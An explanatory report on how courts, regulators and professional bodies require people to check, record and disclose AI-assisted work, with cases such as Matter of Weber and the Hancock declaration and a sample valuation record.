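The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced a version issued six months earlier. Judges remain personally responsible for material produced in their name, according to Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated*. AI may help them summarise long texts, but the guidance warns against using it for legal research or analysis, as Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* explains.

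The guidance says that AI is a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify independently, but that it may remind her of material she would recognise as correct. This distinction is sensible, because a judge new to an area of law may be able to assess an answer only by its fluency. It is harder to apply to summaries, because even an expert may not notice an omission.

### Surveyors, auditors, doctors, officials and journalists

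Outside law, the rules usually make clear who is responsible but are less specific about how to check.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has a standard on the responsible use of AI that took effect in March 2026 and binds its members worldwide. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued its recommendations in April 2024. The British government published its *AI Playbook* for civil servants in February 2025. The Associated Press (AP), an international news agency, published standards for its journalists in August 2023.

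| Body | What must people check? | Against what? | Does the duty vary with risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICS | Surveyors assess outputs that materially affect their services | Their own knowledge, experience and professional scepticism | Yes, and firms can sample outputs produced in large volumes |
| FRC | Audit firms assess tools, and audit teams assess the evidence the tools produce | Existing auditing standards | Yes |
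| FSMB | Doctors assess AI recommendations before acting on them | Clinical judgement and the usual standard of care | The doctor is responsible in every case |
| *AI Playbook* | Officials validate high-risk decisions influenced by AI, and teams test tools before and after release | Tests that each team designs | Yes |
| AP | Journalists vet any AI output they might publish | AP's normal rules on sources | No |

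AP's rule is the simplest. Its journalists must treat anything a generative AI tool produces as "unvetted source material", much like a tip from a stranger, which they already know to confirm elsewhere before publishing. The rule works just as well when a wrong answer is convincing, because journalists don't have to judge whether an answer looks right.

The surveyors' standard places more responsibility on the individual. An experienced local surveyor may see at once that an AI valuation of a house is far too high, but she could miss an error of 8%. When a firm produces too many outputs to assess individually, RICS provides for regular random sampling instead. Sampling can catch errors that nobody suspected, and repeating it can reveal that an update has made a tool worse, but it does not help clients whose wrong valuations fall outside the sample.

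The FRC's guidance creates no new requirements. It works through an example in which an AI tool helps auditors choose which accounting entries to examine. The most damaging mistake would be for the tool to leave out a fraudulent entry, and an auditor who examined only the selected entries would never see it. To find out how often this happens, the firm would have to examine some of the entries the tool did not select.

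The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on generative AI in health care warns that AI can encourage automation bias, in which health professionals overlook errors they would otherwise have caught. This is a problem for rules that rely on professionals to check AI outputs. The guidance's recommendations are for governments, developers and health-care providers as well as individual doctors.

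### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias", and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet.

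They will also not cover most everyday chatbot use. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications and those that help judges research and apply the law, but a consultant who asks ChatGPT to analyse a spreadsheet is not normally using a high-risk system.

The Act has a more general provision on training. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that develop or use AI to do what they could to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In November 2025, the European Commission proposed softening this duty.

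Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because people who know about a bias can still show it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT-4o had all taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, yet those given some flawed recommendations scored lower than the rest.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule tells the people in charge what to do, whereas a duty to stay aware of a bias leaves them to work that out.

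### Rules that depend on noticing errors

Many of these bodies tell their members to use professional judgement. This protects people only if members notice when an AI output is wrong, or at least when it needs a closer look. The experiments with radiologists and consultants suggest that even experts often fail to notice.

The State Bar of California warns in its guidance that generative AI encourages people to trust its outputs because they sound confident and human. The State Bar's main remedy is for lawyers to apply their independent judgement to every output, but confident wording is likely to affect that judgement too.

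The Sixth Circuit's standard, the duty in *Ayinde* and AP's rule on sources all tell people to compare the output with something outside the tool, rather than judge whether it seems right. A lawyer who looks up every citation doesn't have to rely on her suspicions about which ones are wrong. If she looks up only the ones that seem doubtful, and her suspicions are no better than chance, she will do no better than with a random spot check.

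Doctors and lawyers still need judgement when there is no database to consult. No official record gives the right diagnosis for a new patient or the best strategy for a lawsuit, so they could not follow a rule that required them to verify such things. The best a professional body can do is help its members know when to be suspicious. Bush repeats a useful warning in a footnote to *Whiting* that AI is more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports the point a lawyer wants to make. A lawyer can often recognise that situation before she asks the question. If a chatbot finds the perfect case for an argument she could not otherwise support, she should read that case first.

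Professional bodies respond to the objection that people miss errors by saying that somebody must answer for the work, and an AI tool cannot pay compensation, lose a licence or explain itself to a judge. Mondaq describes professional accountability as the premise of California's new law, under which AI may assist but the lawyer remains responsible. WilmerHale reports that when the Ninth Circuit punished the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche*, it stressed that it was punishing them for breaking duties that apply however someone prepares a brief, not for using AI.

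Holding professionals responsible for AI errors can prevent those errors if they have the means to find them. A lawyer can look up a citation within minutes, so the threat of a penalty gives her a reason to do it. The case for holding someone responsible is weaker when they have little chance of catching the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

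Ben Green, who studies technology policy, reached a similar conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can make a flawed system seem safe. He proposed that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to show that people can oversee it effectively. A hospital following this proposal would test whether its doctors catch a tool's errors on old cases, including cases the tool actually got wrong, before they rely on it for patients. The hospital would then share responsibility for choosing a tool that its staff could not supervise.

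The strictest rules, lawyers' professional duties, also don't apply to many of the people who file invented cases. People who represented themselves account for more than half of the American entries in Charlotin's database. They can face penalties under court rules, but no professional body trains them or sends them guidance.

### Whether guidance changes what people do

The evidence on whether guidance changes behaviour is mostly indirect. Lawyers in England and Wales already had plenty of published guidance on AI when the two cases in *Ayinde* arose, and the High Court concluded that guidance on its own was insufficient. The judges had seen the guidance fail, so their opinion was informed, but courts rarely hear about the lawyers who followed it.

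Counts of known cases don't show whether the guidance works either. Known cases involving American lawyers rose steeply after the ABA issued its opinion, but they might have risen even faster without it. A written policy doesn't guarantee that lawyers will check AI outputs, since the firm in the Chicago Housing Authority case had one.

When the FRC reviewed the UK's six largest audit firms in 2025, it found that they generally did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Without this monitoring, a firm can't tell whether its staff check AI output properly or just confirm that they have, and regulators can't learn much from the firm either.

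Researchers could use California's new law to get better evidence. They could draw a random sample of court filings from before September 2026, when the governor signed the law, and after January 2027, in California and in a state without such a law, and look up every citation themselves. Filings from between those dates should be left out because some lawyers may have changed their habits when they heard about the law. If invented cases declined more in California than in the other state, the law probably helped. Researchers would also need to read some of the cited cases to catch lawyers who had stopped citing invented cases but still misquoted real ones.

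## How professionals are asked to justify AI-assisted work

A professional's duties to check an AI output apply before she uses it. Afterwards, a client, judge or regulator may ask how she reached her conclusion. She should be able to say which tool she used and for what, what she checked, and why the conclusion holds without assuming the AI was right.

Professionals who are asked to justify AI-assisted work may have to disclose that they used AI, document their prompts, outputs and checks, and defend the result with reasons that don't depend on the AI. A consultant who prints "prepared with the help of AI" on a report has disclosed her use of AI, but the client still can't tell whether the figures are right.

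### An expert who could not explain his calculation

*Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024) dealt with an expert witness who had used the chatbot Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his figures. Owen Weber claimed that his aunt, who managed his trust, should have sold the trust's house in the Bahamas. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have gained if she had put $250,000 from a sale into an index fund at the end of 2004.

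Ranson could not remember what he had asked Copilot, say which sources it had used, or explain how it reached an answer. He seems to have testified only ten days after the date on his report. Judge Schopf asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He acknowledged that the differences were small but wrote that any variation raised doubts about its reliability.

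Copilot's answers varied by about 0.3%, which would hardly matter in an estimate of this kind. Ranson's starting date mattered far more, because the trust did not own the house until 2008. At the average growth rate implied by Copilot's first answer, about 8.7% a year, starting three years later would lower the total by more than a fifth. Ranson's report also left out the $485,000 the trust received for the house in 2022. Schopf had rejected the estimate for reasons like these before he turned to AI. Even if Copilot had given the same answer every time, that would only have confirmed the arithmetic in a calculation based on wrong assumptions.

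Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It recommended having experts verify them, and he took this as a sign that its developers knew it needed supervision. But a chatbot's statement about its own reliability is also generated text, and a tool that answered "yes" would not have been more accurate.

The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the evidence should then go through a Frye hearing, in which a New York court decides whether experts in the relevant field generally accept a method. Ranson insisted that experts in his field accepted tools like Copilot, but he could not name a publication that said so. In an earlier case, *People v. Wakefield*, New York courts had accepted software for analysing DNA after experts explained its mathematics and presented peer-reviewed articles.

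*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the *Weber* ruling did not need a special duty to disclose AI use, because experts already have to show their work. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over for the other side to check. This is persuasive for *Weber*, where a spreadsheet would have shown the wrong starting date. Still, a duty to disclose AI use helps opponents who would not otherwise know to ask about it.

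### Invented sources in expert reports

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, wrote a declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* for Minnesota's attorney general, who was defending a state law on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). The declaration had three citation errors, including two citations of studies that did not exist. Hancock could explain how the errors happened. According to Dechert (2024), he gave GPT-4o bullet points to turn into paragraphs and put "[cite]" where he meant to add references later. GPT-4o replaced the placeholders with invented sources, and he did not notice when he reviewed the draft.

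Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) reports that Hancock knew and agreed with the claims, and that one of the missing references was to one of his own articles. Judge Laura Provinzino did not object to his using AI for research. But in January 2025 she excluded the declaration, writing that the fake sources shattered his credibility with the court, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025).

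The judge had good reason to care about the false references, even though a false reference does not make the claim next to it false, because a court depends on an expert to report accurately what the research shows. Disclosing the use of GPT-4o in advance would have warned readers to look closely, but the references would still have been false, so Hancock needed to open each source before he signed.

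The attorney general's office said it had not known about the fake citations, and Provinzino accepted this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"* (2025) quotes her reminder that lawyers may have to ask expert witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

Sometimes a lawyer uses AI to help prepare an expert's report. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) describes a case in Washington state in which a lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare her experts' reports and that two AI tools had generated the inaccurate citations. The experts had apparently not checked them. The court excluded a report because its invented citations made the opinions unreliable. A record of AI use should therefore name everyone who used AI, not just the person who signed the report.

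### AI evidence without an expert

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, US federal judges decide whether expert testimony is reliable enough to use. The rule covers experts who rely on AI, but it does not clearly apply when someone presents AI output without an expert, for example when a witness ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a proposed Rule 707 that would hold such output to the same standards.

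Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a trial lawyers' association feared the rule would make familiar evidence, such as location data, harder to use, and that other critics worried about the cost of hiring technical experts.

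In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to put it forward. The revised version would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing tests of the system's accuracy.

Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that specialists consulted by the committee in October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported in November that officials were moving towards shelving the proposed rule. Even if they revive it, the rule is years away, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years.

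The draft's explanatory note is useful even without legal force. It suggests asking whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, what records it keeps, and whether its output "can be reproduced or audited".

### From disclosing AI use to certifying the result

Lawyers face a confusing mix of court orders about using AI in filings. Mondaq puts the number at 797 but gives no source. It lists the federal trial courts for northern Texas, New Jersey and northern Illinois among those that require disclosure of AI use.

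Some courts now ask lawyers to vouch for their citations instead of saying whether they used AI. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced differing local requirements with a single statewide rule (*In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, 2026). Under the rule, in effect since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing represents that the authorities it cites "exist and are accurately cited". Florida's lower courts may no longer impose their own rules on disclosing AI use or certifying accuracy.

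The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states, has gone further. From 1 January 2027, a signature will certify that a human has independently verified that:

- the cited authorities exist
- the quotations and citations are accurate
- each authority supports the point it is cited for
- the filing complies with the court's rules and with ethical duties.

Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) explains that the court first proposed this only for documents prepared with generative AI, then extended it to every filing. Keckley's *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* (2026) reports that no other federal appeals court had adopted a rule on AI in filings.

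A rule that applies to every filing avoids arguments about whether a grammar checker counts as AI, and it also covers mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit decided not to adopt an AI certification it had considered, and its notice of the decision cited the wrong rule, one about bankruptcy appeals. There is no evidence that AI caused the mistake, according to The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards*, but anyone who had read the cited rule would have noticed the error.

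Critics consider new AI rules unnecessary. Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, argues that invented citations are a problem of competence, which existing duties already cover. A federal case supports her argument. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a judge found that a lawyer had broken Rule 11, an existing rule on signing court papers, by citing a case AI had invented, but decided not to punish him (Greenberg Traurig, *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse*, 2026).

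But courts need to prevent invented citations as well as punish them. A list of specific checks might help a lawyer or an unrepresented person who doesn't know what "reasonable inquiry" involves, though this is unproven.

Lawyers who don't have to disclose AI use at the start may have to explain it later. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit ordered a woman whose brief cited nonexistent cases to identify the AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used. Someone who had kept no records would have to answer from memory, as Ranson did.

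### What surveyors, auditors and researchers record

RICS, the professional body for surveyors, requires its members to assess in writing how reliable an AI output is. They must record their assumptions, their main concerns and whether anything could reduce those concerns, then state whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose. These written reasons help the surveyor defend the result. Members must also tell clients in writing, in advance, when and why they will use AI.

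Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, relies on existing auditing standards. An audit team's records must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and how it reached its conclusions. A spoken explanation alone is not enough. This requirement is a good test for AI-assisted work in general, because the record must make sense to someone who never saw the chat.

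Leading scientific journals differ in how much they ask authors to disclose about their use of AI. Since 2023, *Science* has required authors who use AI to help write a paper to say so in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and to give the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods section. *Nature* asks authors to document their use of language models but exempts AI-assisted copy editing. Neither journal accepts an AI tool as an author. A prompt is useful to readers, but the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day, so authors should also save the output they relied on.

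### A model record for a house valuation

The following record is a made-up example, not an official form. In it, a surveyor uses an AI tool to value a 100-square-metre house. The tool estimates £433,000 from three recent sales nearby.

| Entry | What the surveyor records |
|---|---|
| Question | Market value of the house on 1 October 2026, for a divorce settlement |
| Tool | Product, model version, date of use and who used it |
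| Purpose | Finding comparable sales and suggesting a value, with the client informed in writing beforehand |
| Saved material | The prompt, the files supplied and the complete answer |
| AI's reasoning | Sales at £4,000, £4,200 and £4,800 per square metre, an average of £4,333 |
| Checks | Looked up all three prices in official sale records and all three floor areas in energy certificates |
| Error found | The third house sold for £432,000 and measures 108 square metres, not 90, so the price was £4,000 per square metre |
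| Search for omissions | Searched the sale records for the surrounding streets and found no closer match |
| Conclusion | Average of £4,067 per square metre, or about £407,000, less £12,000 for roof repairs seen on inspection: £395,000 |
| Remaining doubt | Only three sales, and the repair cost is an estimate |
| Responsibility | The surveyor's name, signature and date |

The client could dispute the £12,000 or suggest a fourth sale without knowing anything about language models. Another surveyor could recalculate the value from the sale records without AI. If the surveyor had only written "AI valuation reviewed", nobody could tell whether she had looked up the floor areas, and an error of £38,000 might have gone unnoticed.

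A record like this can still be false or incomplete, since someone can write "checked" without checking. Specific entries make false claims harder to write and easier to detect. Hancock did review his draft, so a box marked "reviewed" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the problem. A list of who had opened each source and which page contained the evidence would have exposed it. Mondaq advises lawyers to record who verified each citation and when, partly because such a record could persuade a judge that they acted in good faith.

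How detailed a record should be depends on the stakes. A surveyor who uses AI to shorten an email needs no record, while one whose valuation may end up in court should save everything listed in the table. Much of this record takes only a few minutes if she writes it as she works.

### The trust penalty for disclosure

Disclosing AI use lets other people decide how closely to examine a piece of work, but it can make them trust its author less. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found this loss of trust in a series of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed AI use.

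People who often used AI themselves also had less trust in those who disclosed using it. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory did not prevent it either. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people see work done with AI as less legitimate, or less proper.

The experiments measured trust but not the quality of the work, so they can't show whether the lost trust was deserved. Students are right to trust a professor's AI-assisted grades less if those grades are less accurate, but if he checked every grade carefully, they may be penalising him for being honest about using AI.

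The penalty gives people a reason to keep quiet, but University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that being exposed later seems to reduce trust even more. Suppose disclosure would lower trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 30. On average, she would lose less trust by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. Many people could reasonably expect never to be found out, so voluntary disclosure will probably miss much of the AI use that clients would want to know about.

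Mandatory disclosure would reveal more AI use, but only if people comply, and those who do would still lose trust. This loss of trust may fade as AI use becomes common, though nobody knows how quickly. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in news written with AI, but in its experiment with news readers, not every disclosure created this trade-off.

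Florida and the Tenth Circuit avoid singling out AI users by having everyone certify the same thing. This works well for citations, because a judge can look up a case without knowing how the lawyer found it, but less well when the AI output is itself the evidence. If Ranson had kept quiet about Copilot, the other side could not have asked what he had typed into it. A sensible compromise would require disclosure when AI contributes to a conclusion the reader can't easily check, and exempt uses such as correcting grammar.

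### Whether AI results must be repeatable

For the test, Schopf assumed that a reliable tool would give the same answer each time. Language models often don't, because they choose each word partly at random. A professional can save the prompt, keep to one model version and choose settings that reduce variation, but usually can't guarantee an identical answer. The developer may also withdraw the model before a case comes to court.

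Requiring identical outputs would also not ensure accuracy, since three matching answers in *Weber* would still have started from the wrong year. Courts accept that two human valuers may reach different prices, but expect each to explain the evidence and method well enough for somebody else to test the result.

A more reasonable requirement is an exact record of what the AI produced and a conclusion that others can reach without the AI. This is often easy for a calculation. Ranson could have asked Copilot to help him design a spreadsheet, then checked the formulas and entered the fund's published returns himself. Copilot might have suggested a different layout on another day, but the finished spreadsheet would give the same total every time, and the other side could change the starting date to see how the total changed.

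When nobody can work out the answer independently, as with a facial recognition match, the best substitute is evidence of how often the system is wrong in similar cases. Under the draft note to Rule 707, experts could defend a process they can't fully explain if they show that it has a low error rate. But the error rate has to be measured on many cases. A program that made no mistakes on 200 pairs of photographs with known answers could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

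Repeated runs can still help a professional judge how far to trust a result. If three runs produce valuations of £390,000, £395,000 and £460,000 for the same house, she should find out what changed before using any of them. Averaging them would hide the difference. An AI agent may consult different sources on each run, so she also needs a log of what it searched, opened and ignored, because the final answer alone won't show why two runs differed.
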